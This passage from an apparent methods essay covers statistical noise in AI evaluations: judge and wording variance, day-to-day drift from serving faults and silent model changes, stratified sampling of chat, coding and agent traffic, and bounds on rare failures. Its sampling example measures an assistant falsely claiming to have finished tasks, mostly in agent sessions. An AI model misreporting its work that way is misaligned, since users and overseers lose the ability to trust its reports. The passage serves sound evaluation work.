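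Messing estimated these terms for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that checks for unsafe answers on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm. He had three judge models score 141 answers from four commercial models. Differences in strictness between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%. The wording contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%.

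These percentages are shares of the error in an average, after division by the numbers of items, judges and wordings in Messing's design, so the same components would give different shares in another design. The answers were fixed before the judging began, so the wordings were versions of the judge's instructions, and the study did not measure how the tested models would respond to reworded requests. The judge component rests on three judges. Removing any one of them left the judge-related terms between 68% and 83% of the variance, which suggests that no single judge caused the result, but three judges are too few to learn much about judges in general.

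The decision study then compared 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as using one of each and cut the error by only another 5%. Without spending more, an evaluator could reduce the standard error by 9% by having more judges score fewer answers.

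The results were different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, which needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the wording terms made up 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The best plan was to use every available question first, then use the remaining budget for more wordings. At large budgets, this gave about half the error of a plan that used one wording throughout.

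A confidence interval that ignores differences between judges becomes less reliable as data accumulate. Messing tested this on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. He treated the average verdict of three judges under five wordings as the truth, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one wording. With 100 contests, the intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because each interval had narrowed around a single judge's average verdict.

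An agent's harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step, can be a similar source of noise. Messing re-analysed results for 17 models, run in six harnesses, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The published intervals, which count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models in the ranking. Intervals that also allowed for different tasks and harnesses separated none of them.

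Anand examined the judge's effect on rankings with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems by nine judge models. Here the quantity of interest is relative, as in the essay example, so a judge who is strict with everyone does no damage. Damage comes from the system-by-judge interaction, for instance when one judge likes the style of a particular model. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, and 0.8 is the conventional standard. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, the reliability can rise only to

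σ²(system)/(σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a model judge scores, this limit was 0.60 for all nine judges. One judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of questions.

The limit depends on how judges are asked to score. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and model answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3 on the same questions. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving marks, one judge was enough, but the order of the answers affected the choice.

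Adding judges would therefore help the company more than adding runs if the judges disagree as much as they did in Messing's study. Averaging across judges reduces only the errors on which they differ, not the errors they share.

### Whether a pilot's components carry over

The evidence is mostly against a company estimating noise components in one pilot and using them for years, or borrowing them from a published study.

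When scores are 0 or 1, the variance components must add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. If the company's model improves from 90% to 95%, the total falls from 0.090 to 0.048, so at least one of the old components must be wrong. In the programming study, the item component on the same 99 problems was 0.22 for Qwen-Turbo, which passed about a third of them, and 0.09 for Gemini 3 Flash, which passed about four-fifths. Their ceilings were 1.05 and 1.71, the lowest and highest in the study. Switching between the two versions of the instructions changed a model's ceiling much less, by a median of 0.05.

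The variance components also depend on what the evaluator scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. They scored the same answers for originality and for the number of ideas. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Variation between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas.

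Some prompts in that study told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid obvious ideas, which changed the task as well as the wording. Messing would not count such prompts as samples of one wording factor, and an accident in his own MMLU test supports this rule. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they reached one. He excluded that wording, but if he had kept it and scored the cut-off answers as wrong, wording's share of the variance would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

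The choice of questions has a similar effect on published advice about how many runs to take. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studied how reliably language models recommend brands. The reliability of a five-run average was 0.96 for answers to 250 different questions, but 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52, for five versions of one question about gifts. Different questions produce very different numbers of brands, so the run noise is small by comparison. The five versions produced similar numbers, so the variation was mostly noise.

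The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but some of its results came from artificial data that the analysis program had generated. The corrected version withdraws those numbers and recommends running a pilot, then calculating the number of runs as four times the run variance divided by the variance between cells, where a cell is a combination of prompt and model. The factor of four comes from setting the reliability to 0.8. Żatuchin works for a company that sells such audits, and the five datasets he re-analysed come from his own research group. But in a separate check on three independent collections of data, the variance formula predicted the results in 37 of 39 cells.

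The result also depends on which judges are used. On MT-Bench, the ceiling for one judge rose from 0.60 to 0.80 when Anand dropped a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, leaving six current models. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 25 to five.

Even on the same test and model, a small pilot gives only rough estimates. Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ceiling on the other half. The typical error was between 0.18 and 0.27, while the quantity of interest, the median ceiling's distance above 1, was only 0.34. Such a pilot can show that repetition will not help much, but it cannot give an exact optimum.

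The method seems to carry over, and the order of the components may too for similar tests. Messing reports that a small pilot led to the same practical advice as a run eight times as large, and that in his standard simulation the calculation always identified the best single improvement. Judges were the largest source of noise in most of his applications that used them. It makes sense for the company to repeat the 600-answer pilot whenever it changes the model, the judge or the kind of request, and to use the components to decide what to add next. It should not rely on the exact standard error they predict.

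None of these pilots could measure the effect of the date. Messing notes that classical testers choose how many raters, items and occasions to use, but his formula for language models has no term for occasions. Żatuchin lists variation over time and between model versions as a separate component, and warns that it looks like ordinary noise in data collected at one time. In the programming study, Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem to the provider in one job, and they state that their checks could not detect drift over time.

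If the company sends all 600 pilot requests on one Monday morning, it will attribute anything peculiar to that morning to the model. Adding requests, wordings or judges on the same morning would not reveal the mistake.

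## Variation from one measurement occasion to the next

Readings from two Mondays will differ by chance, because the requests are sampled and the model's outputs are random. If they differ by more than these two sources can explain, something about the dates must also differ. Occasion variance measures this extra variation, and estimating it requires batches from several dates.

### Estimating the occasion variance

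If the company sends n requests on each occasion, the variance of the batch averages has two parts:

Var(batch averages) = σ²(occasion) + σ²(within)/n

Here σ²(within) is the variance of single scores inside one batch. The company can calculate the left-hand side and the last term from its data, so it gets the occasion variance by subtraction:

σ²(occasion) ≈ s²(batch averages) − s²(within)/n

Suppose the company's 12 Monday readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which fits their range of about 8 points. Their variance is then 6.25 squared points. With the usual variance of 0.09 for a single score, chance contributes 4.5 squared points. The remaining 1.75 is the occasion variance, so on a typical Monday the true refusal rate would be about 1.3 points (the square root of 1.75) above or below its long-run average.

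Twelve readings give only a rough estimate of the variation between occasions. If the readings follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their variance runs from 3.1 to 18.0, so the occasion standard deviation could be anywhere from zero to 3.7 points. A test at the usual 5% level would reject a constant refusal rate only if the readings had a standard deviation above 2.8 points.

Even an occasion variance this small matters more as batches grow. At 200 requests a week, it makes up 28% of the variance of a reading. At 2,000 a week, it makes up 80%, because the variance due to chance falls to a tenth while the occasion variance stays the same.

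The term to subtract must cover only the variation from what the company draws afresh each time. If it sends the same 200 requests with the same wording every Monday, the term is just the run noise, which is 1.35 squared points given the pilot's run component of 0.027. Subtracting 4.5 instead would hide real differences between Mondays, often by making the estimate negative. With 1.35 as the term, a standard deviation of 1.6 points among the 12 readings is enough to make a constant rate implausible.

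### Why one day differs from another

A model's answers depend on the system that serves it, and that system changes from hour to hour. Load alters how many requests a server processes together, which can change the token a model picks when two are nearly tied. Heavy load might also lead a provider to take shortcuts. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, list several that engineers have proposed, such as shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. They have no direct evidence that any provider does this, and Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

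Faults in the serving system are better documented. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. In one, which began on 5 August, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to the model, the share peaked at 0.18%. Two testers who measured the same model on the same day could therefore have reached servers that were configured differently.

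On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers running on Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code had obvious errors. The problem lasted four days for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

In the same week, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed a workaround it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. Without it, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

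Anthropic's own tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". Suppose the invented assistant's model refuses harmful requests ten percentage points less often on a wrongly configured server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the overall refusal rate falls by 0.08 points. If 16% do, it falls by 1.6 points. Noise could hide either drop, because one Monday's reading has a standard error of 2.1 points.

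Routing can also affect a whole batch at once. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If all 200 of the company's requests were routed together, with a 16% chance of reaching the wrong server, the average loss would still be 1.6 points, but it would come as a ten-point drop on about one Monday in six and no drop on the others. The occasion standard deviation would be 3.7 points, and the company could not detect this variation from the scores within a single batch.

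Providers also change models after release. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs just over 100 everyday tests, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, on models from seven providers, most of them daily. In a trial in July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests that the change lowered the score, but one small dip in a noisy series is weak evidence.

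### A reported daily and weekly rhythm

If load affects answers, answer quality should vary with the working day and week. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for this pattern in a fixed August 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent it the same problem ten times at temperature 1.

The problem came from the German Physics Olympiad. It has four statements about how long two batteries can light two bulbs in different circuits, and only one is true. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it classified correctly. The program collected 6,930 answers at 693 time points. A technical failure left another nine time points empty, and Tschisgale and Wulff filled these with the overall average.

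The average score was 0.632, with no sign of a steady rise or fall over the three months. To look for rhythms, the study averaged the ten scores at each time point and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different frequencies and measures the strength, or power, of each. It then repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled versions of the series, since shuffling destroys any rhythm. A wave counted as significant if its power exceeded 95% of the values from the shuffled series at the same frequency.

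Tschisgale and Wulff detected six waves, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They calculate that these waves account for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and together move the score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. No wave had a period of 24 hours, which they attribute to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Such a rhythm would produce waves with periods of about 21 and 28 hours. They advise researchers to spread their measurements evenly over at least one full week.

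The following check, which the paper does not include, uses only arithmetic on the published figures and does not re-analyze the data.

The single scores have a standard deviation of 0.260, so their variance is 0.0676. If the model's behaviour never changed, averages of ten scores would have a variance of 0.0676/10 = 0.00676. The paper does not report the actual variance of the averages, but the powers of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance, the total variance is about 0.00686. The nine filled-in points lower this figure slightly, and without them it would be about 0.00695.

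The averages therefore varied only slightly more than chance predicts. Differences between occasions, rhythmic or not, account for about 2 to 3% of their variance, which corresponds to an occasion standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If regular waves made up a fifth of the variance, the averages would have had a variance of about 0.0080.

Such data can still produce a share of 20.3%, because pure noise also has power at every frequency. Some frequencies have more power than others by chance, so adding up the strongest ones gives a sizeable share of the total even when there is no rhythm.

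The significance test doesn't prevent this. Tschisgale and Wulff analysed the series in stretches of 175 time points, which gives about 88 frequencies, and tested each frequency separately at the 5% level. For a model with no rhythm, about four should pass by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass in about 28% of experiments on such a model.

The periods of the six waves are not strong evidence either. A daily rhythm that changes over the week can produce waves at any whole number of cycles per week. The frequencies in the analysis are about a third of a cycle per week apart, so each is within two steps of a predicted wave, and almost any set of peaks would have seemed to fit.

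GPT-4o may still have behaved differently at different hours. A variance estimated from 693 averages is uncertain by about 5%, so the data are compatible with no occasion variance and also with an occasion share of about 14%, or a standard deviation of about 0.03. The check also relies on rounded figures, and the experiment covers one problem and one model. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and code, so anyone can calculate the variance within each group of ten directly and test only the two periods the theory predicts, 24 hours and seven days, instead of 88 frequencies.

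### Other searches for differences between days

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, looked for the same daily and weekly patterns in much more data. Between March and May 2026, they collected 50,173 time-stamped answers from seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems to questions from nine benchmarks. When they predicted whether an answer was correct from the question, adding the hour explained at most another 0.11% of the variance in any system, and adding the day of the week at most another 0.04%.

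These percentages are shares of the variance of single answers, so they aren't directly comparable with shares of the variance of averages. An hourly effect that makes up 0.11% of the variance of single answers makes up about 1% of the variance of an average of ten, but about 18% for an average of 200. At a refusal rate of 90%, the effect would have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between hours. The true effect is probably smaller, because estimating 24 hourly levels also fits some noise.

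The result is strong evidence against a large daily rhythm in these systems, but a smaller one could still exist and matter to a company comparing large batches. The result also covers only differences that repeat, since a fault on one Tuesday in April would hardly affect the average for Tuesdays.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether providers send different accounts to different systems. For each of four systems, three accounts each answered the same 200 questions three times. ChatGPT's accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The occasion formula also applies with accounts in place of dates. The variance between the three accounts is 3.3 squared points, of which independent answers would produce 1.1. The remaining 2.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But with only three accounts, a spread that wide arises by chance 8% of the time.

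For the Claude and Gemini systems, the formula gives a negative number. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points across accounts, while independent answers would produce 1.1 to 1.5. Every account answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty did not add to the spread between accounts, and the formula's term for independent answers was too large.

Variation over time has been tested less in agent tasks. Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, had teams of GPT-4.1 agents search simulated particle-collision data for signs of a new particle. They ran the same task 16 times a day on five days, including a weekend. The average results stayed fairly stable, and the clearest difference was that the service responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday,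 which they regard as ordinary fluctuation. That seems right, but with only 16 runs a day, a failure rate of 15% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected only very large differences between days.

Daily testing with one reading per day cannot settle whether a model's performance really changes from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude from results for 17 to 31 August 2026 that performance varies meaningfully from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August, but lower on 23 and 26 August. Over the whole period, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%.

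Chance can explain these reversals. Suppose run noise makes up a quarter of the variance of a single score, as it did for the median model in the programming study by Zhou and colleagues. The standard error is then about 2.2 points for a daily score from about 100 fixed tests, and about 3.2 points for the difference between two models. Two models whose true scores never change and lie one point apart would swap places on nearly four days in ten. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they can't process images and took only 35 tests, which makes their scores noisier. A second run on the same day would have measured the noise directly.

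### Two runs a day for thirty days

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), and to rate 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. One configuration was from Mistral, one from Google's Gemini and three from Anthropic's Claude, two of which were the same model at different effort settings. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked every question twice a day through the ordinary chat interfaces, with the second run immediately after the first.

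When Vasilyev repeated the questions about presidential actions on the same day, the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than same-day scores. Except for Mistral, scores 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores one day apart.

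The jump between the same day and the next may not be occasion variance, because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items every day and kept the same order for both runs of a day. The next day's prompt therefore differed in item order as well as date. He attributes most of the jump to the new order, since one more day of news can hardly change a judgment of something a president did years ago. The gap barely widened on later days, which also had new orders, and this supports his explanation. He acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of order and date.

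He could have separated the effects of date and order with the same number of prompts by using the same order for every first run that month and shuffling only the second run each day. The first runs would then differ from day to day because of the date and chance, and the two runs within a day would differ because of the order and chance.

The daily readings also revealed three changes in the services themselves.

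| Service | Days affected | What a user could notice | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | If asked, it gave August 2026 as its knowledge cutoff instead of January 2026 | Comments 16% longer; average rating of the reforms down from 3.67 to 3.41 |
| Mistral | From 27 September onwards | A renamed menu option and, a day later, a missing one | Average size of scores down from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, down from 4.05 to 2.92 |
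| Claude Opus 5, at both effort settings | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Scores of zero up to 8% and 14%, from 0.3% and 2.5% on the other days before 22 September |

The evidence that Sonnet changed is fairly convincing because the cutoff dates came from a separate question. The answers shifted on the same days as the reported cutoff, and they returned to normal on 22 September, when Sonnet briefly gave the old date again. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Mistral's answers shifted when his account moved to a new version of the product. For five of the eight quantities he compared, the range of daily values after the move did not overlap the range before it.

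The Opus episode needs more caution, because Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days by looking at the results. He therefore compared all the days before 22 September, a date he had not chosen, with all the days from then on. Anthropic released the next Opus model on that date. Of the 12 quantities, 11 still differed significantly. The cause is unknown, and Anthropic's published instructions for the model show no change during the month.

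These changes do not follow the bell curve assumed in the interval for the company's 12 Mondays. Two were episodes of about a week, and the third was a step that lasted until the end of the month. Someone who measured only on Mondays would have had one affected reading out of five for Opus, on 21 September, and would probably have dismissed it as noise. For Mistral, the last three Monday readings would have differed from the first two, and an average of all five would have described neither version of the service. Occasion variance is a useful summary when many small causes come and go, but not when the system has been replaced.

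Vasilyev's chatbots were consumer products, whose providers can change the hidden instructions at any time. A fixed model snapshot accessed through an API should change less, although Anthropic's faults in 2025 also affected API customers.

### Repeating within and between occasions

To measure occasion variance, an evaluator has to repeat readings both within and across occasions while changing nothing else. The variation within an occasion shows how much chance contributes, and any additional variation across occasions shows what the date adds. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues had no repeats within a day, and Vasilyev changed the order of his items between days. Tschisgale and Wulff had both kinds of repeat and changed nothing else, so their published figures are enough for a rough estimate of occasion variance.

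The company could estimate the run variance without sending more requests. Instead of sending 200 new requests every Monday, it could send 100 requests twice, a few minutes apart, with the same instructions, order, settings, account and judge. When scores are 0 or 1, the run variance is half the share of requests on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 5.4% of requests, the run variance is 0.027.

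Run noise adds 0.027/200, or 1.35 squared points, to the variance of a Monday average, the same as for 200 fixed requests sent once, because it depends on the total number of answers. If the 12 Monday averages have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the occasion variance is 3.24 − 1.35 = 1.89 squared points, and the occasion standard deviation is 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the occasion standard deviation is 0.5 to 2.8 points, compared with zero to 3.7 points with fresh requests.

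The price is a rougher estimate for the whole pool, so the company should use its fixed set only to compare Mondays.

Two runs a few minutes apart also miss any change within the day. On 28 September, Vasilyev's Sonnet gave different knowledge cutoffs at two times of day. An extra batch in the evening would show whether such changes affect refusals.

The server running the judge model can also change, which may alter its grades. To check for this, the company can save a few hundred old answers and have the judge grade them again every Monday. If the scores shift by more than they vary when the judge grades the same answers repeatedly in one day, the judge has changed. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest a similar check on the model being evaluated, in which researchers run an open model on their own machines alongside the hosted one. If shared servers cause the variation, the local model should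 not show it.

An evaluator comparing two systems can avoid most of the problem by testing both at the same time. Wang and colleagues had every session prepare its prompt and wait until all the others were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. Temporary conditions that affect both systems equally then cancel out of the difference, as the difficulty of a shared question does. A fault in only one system does not cancel, and the evaluator still has to repeat the comparison on other days to find out whether the difference lasts.

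## Sampling and weighting deployment contexts

The Monday batches measure how the assistant treats harmful requests from one pool and don't cover the rest of its work in chat, coding and agent settings. Suppose the company wants to know how often the assistant misbehaves in ordinary use, for instance by claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. The company grades a sample of conversations and finds misbehaviour in 0.1% of chats, 0.5% of coding sessions and 4% of agent sessions. In its logs, 80% of conversations are chats, 15% coding sessions and 5% agent sessions.

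### One rate from three contexts

To estimate the rate that users encounter, the company multiplies each context's rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.08% + 0.075% + 0.20% ≈ 0.36%

Agent work makes up 5% of conversations but more than half of the misbehaviour. If it grows to 15% of traffic at the expense of chat, the overall misbehaviour rate roughly doubles to about 0.75% (0.07% + 0.075% + 0.60%), even though the model hasn't changed.

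A company that tracked only the total would probably blame the model. If it keeps the three rates and the traffic mix separately, it can calculate one total for tracking the model and another for telling customers what to expect. The first applies a fixed mix, such as January's, so it changes only when behaviour within a context changes. The second applies the current mix. Epidemiologists similarly apply a fixed age distribution when they compare death rates between countries.

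The shares need as much care as the rates. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from chat to agent work adds 0.039 points to the total. If the company forecasts an agent share of 5% and it turns out to be 8%, the forecast total is 0.12 points too low, a third of the original rate. A rate per conversation should also be weighted by shares of conversations, not messages, because an agent session can include hundreds of tool calls, which gives agent work a much larger share of messages than of conversations.

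### How many conversations to grade in each context

Stratified sampling means dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. If context h has a traffic share W, a single-score variance σ² and n graded conversations, the variance of the weighted total is the sum over contexts of

W²σ²/n

Suppose the company can grade 10,000 conversations. Proportional allocation assigns 8,000 to chat, 1,500 to coding and 500 to agent work. The standard error of the total is then 0.059 points, only slightly lower than the 0.060 points from drawing 10,000 conversations at random without strata.

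Grading one more conversation in a context lowers the variance of the estimate by about W²σ²/n², where W is the context's share of deployment, σ is the standard deviation of its scores, and n is the number of conversations graded there. The company should move grading to contexts where this reduction is larger until the reductions are equal, which happens when n is proportional to Wσ. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it alongside proportional allocation, which instead minimises an error bound that holds however much the scores vary within each context. Proportional allocation therefore suits an evaluator who knows nothing about that variation.

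In the example, the standard deviations of single scores are 3.2 points for chat, 7.1 for coding and 19.6 for agent work. Multiplying each by its setting's share of traffic gives 2.5, 1.1 and 1.0, so agent work gets about a fifth of the graded conversations. The last column of the table weights the same graded conversations by the new traffic mix, in which agent work makes up 15%.

| Design | Chat | Coding | Agent | Standard error, old mix (points) | Standard error, new mix (points) |
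|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.137 |
| Share × standard deviation | 5,537 | 2,317 | 2,146 | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| Equal | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.050 | 0.066 |

A proportional design would need about 16,600 conversations to match Neyman allocation under the old mix. The equal split is nearly as good as Neyman allocation under the old mix and better under the new one, so it is probably the best of the three designs for a company that expects its agent traffic to grow.

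If the company samples contexts in different proportions from its traffic, it has to weight the results by each context's share of traffic. Under Neyman allocation, it would find about 103 cases of misbehaviour in its 10,000 conversations. The unweighted rate of 1.0% would be almost three times the true rate.

The usual rule also accounts for cost by dividing Wσ by the square root of the cost of one conversation. If an agent session costs 25 times as much to run and grade as a chat or coding session, agent sessions should make up about 5% of the conversations, but they would still take more than half of the budget. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, allocates its effort by variance and cost in this way, after a pilot on 5% of the items in each group.

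Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so the allocation depends on a pilot that can get them wrong. If the company piloted 200 conversations in each context, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in chat. It would then estimate the chat standard deviation as zero and, following the rule literally, sample no further conversations from a context with 80% of the traffic. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns about the opposite mistake, in which a few unlucky early scores make a group look noisier than it is, so it gets too much of the budget. It proposes drawing a plausible variance for each group at random from the range that fits the data so far, taking the next observation where it would help most given those variances, and repeating. This way, groups with uncertain variances keep getting some observations.

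Evaluators can also guess the variation without a pilot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a small model answer every benchmark question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They used the small model's consistency to decide how many of the larger model's answers to check in each group. With 70 checked answers, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, and on average they needed 22.9% fewer checked answers for the same precision. They proved that the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as every group is sampled, so a bad guess only makes it less precise. As a precaution, they added 0.75 to the guessed standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no question was more than 1.7 times as likely to be checked as any other, apart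 from rounding.

Relying heavily on guesses about variation can increase the error. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used existing automatic scores to guess how much human ratings would vary in each group. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the error for 13 of 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, and raised it for the others, by as much as 71.7%. The guesses helped when the automatic scores tracked the variation in the human ratings. The best allocation also depends on how the evaluator will use the result. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds that when evaluators decide whether to accept an update as the labels come in, Neyman allocation can undersample the prompts that most limit the decision.

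### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

Often the sample already exists and its mix of contexts does not match the traffic. Suppose the company has 10,000 graded conversations from a stress test, of which 9,000 are agent sessions, 800 are coding sessions and 200 are chats. It can weight each conversation by its context's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. Each chat then counts 40 times, each coding session 1.9 times and each agent session 0.06 times.

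The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision:

ESS = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size (ESS) here is 310. Only 200 chats represent four-fifths of the traffic, and the other 9,800 conversations can't make up for that small number. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives the equivalent formula ESS/n = 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It also recommends reporting the heaviest item's share of the total weight.

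*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on replacing consumer surveys with language models, suggests that an effective sample above 10% of the original is adequate, and that reweighting is possible but imprecise between 1% and 10%. The stress test, at 3%, falls in the imprecise range. Published comparisons often have larger effective samples. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights test questions to compare pairs of models fairly, the median effective sample across 120 comparisons was 90% of the original, although the lowest was 14%.

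The formula for effective sample size assumes that scores vary equally in every group, so it can mislead when they don't. The equal split in the table has an effective sample size of about 5,000, yet its standard error is smaller than that of 10,000 proportionally drawn conversations because it drew more conversations from the contexts where scores vary most. The company should use the effective sample size as a warning and calculate the standard error directly.

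Reweighting can overturn a conclusion. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests whether models can spot illicit financial transactions, which make up 0.12% of its full test data. To save money, the test keeps every illicit transaction but only a sample of the legitimate ones. On this smaller set, GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 46.4%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit transactions caught. After reweighting to match the full data, the model's score was 0.236%, slightly below the 0.246% a program would get by flagging everything. Reweighting also changed the ranking of models. The rankings before and after reweighting had a correlation of 0.64 on this dataset and 0.94 on another, where 1 means the same order.

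Evaluators can reweight a sample only if they know how it was selected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's answers broke the harassment rules on a set of difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On a sample representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated 0.056%, about 300 times lower. Evaluators can't reweight the first result to estimate the second unless somebody recorded how likely each conversation was to enter the difficult set. Reweighting also can't make up for a context missing from the sample.

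### When nothing goes wrong in the sample

Suppose the company grades 100,000 conversations for a serious kind of misbehaviour and finds none. The rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the probability of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^100,000, which is close to e^(−100,000p). This falls to 5% when 100,000p is about 3, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.003%. For any sample of n conversations without a case, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

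Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one case in 100,000 samples.

The bound applies to the whole mix of conversations and is much weaker for each context. If 5,000 of them were agent sessions, the agent rate could be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a shift towards agent work would push the overall rate past the bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states in its change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

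Measuring a rare rate takes far more data than bounding it. If the company finds k cases, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by √k, so reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate takes 25 cases. Finding 25 cases takes about 25,000 conversations at a rate of 0.1% and more than 800,000 at 0.003%. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

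Importance sampling makes rare answers more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, samples answers from that version and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. In 1,000 tries, the unsafe version gives about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of one thousandth, while the original has about a 10% chance of giving any. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, so the evaluator still has to average over the prompts that users send. Individual weights are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that estimators that weight each question separately did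 no better than random sampling on their benchmarks, because a question that the small model wrongly predicted to be easy got a very large weight.

### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Before release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to grade, but it has plenty with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records to forecast a new model's safety. They drew user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to that message, calling this part the prefix. They discarded the old model's reply and had the new model write one.

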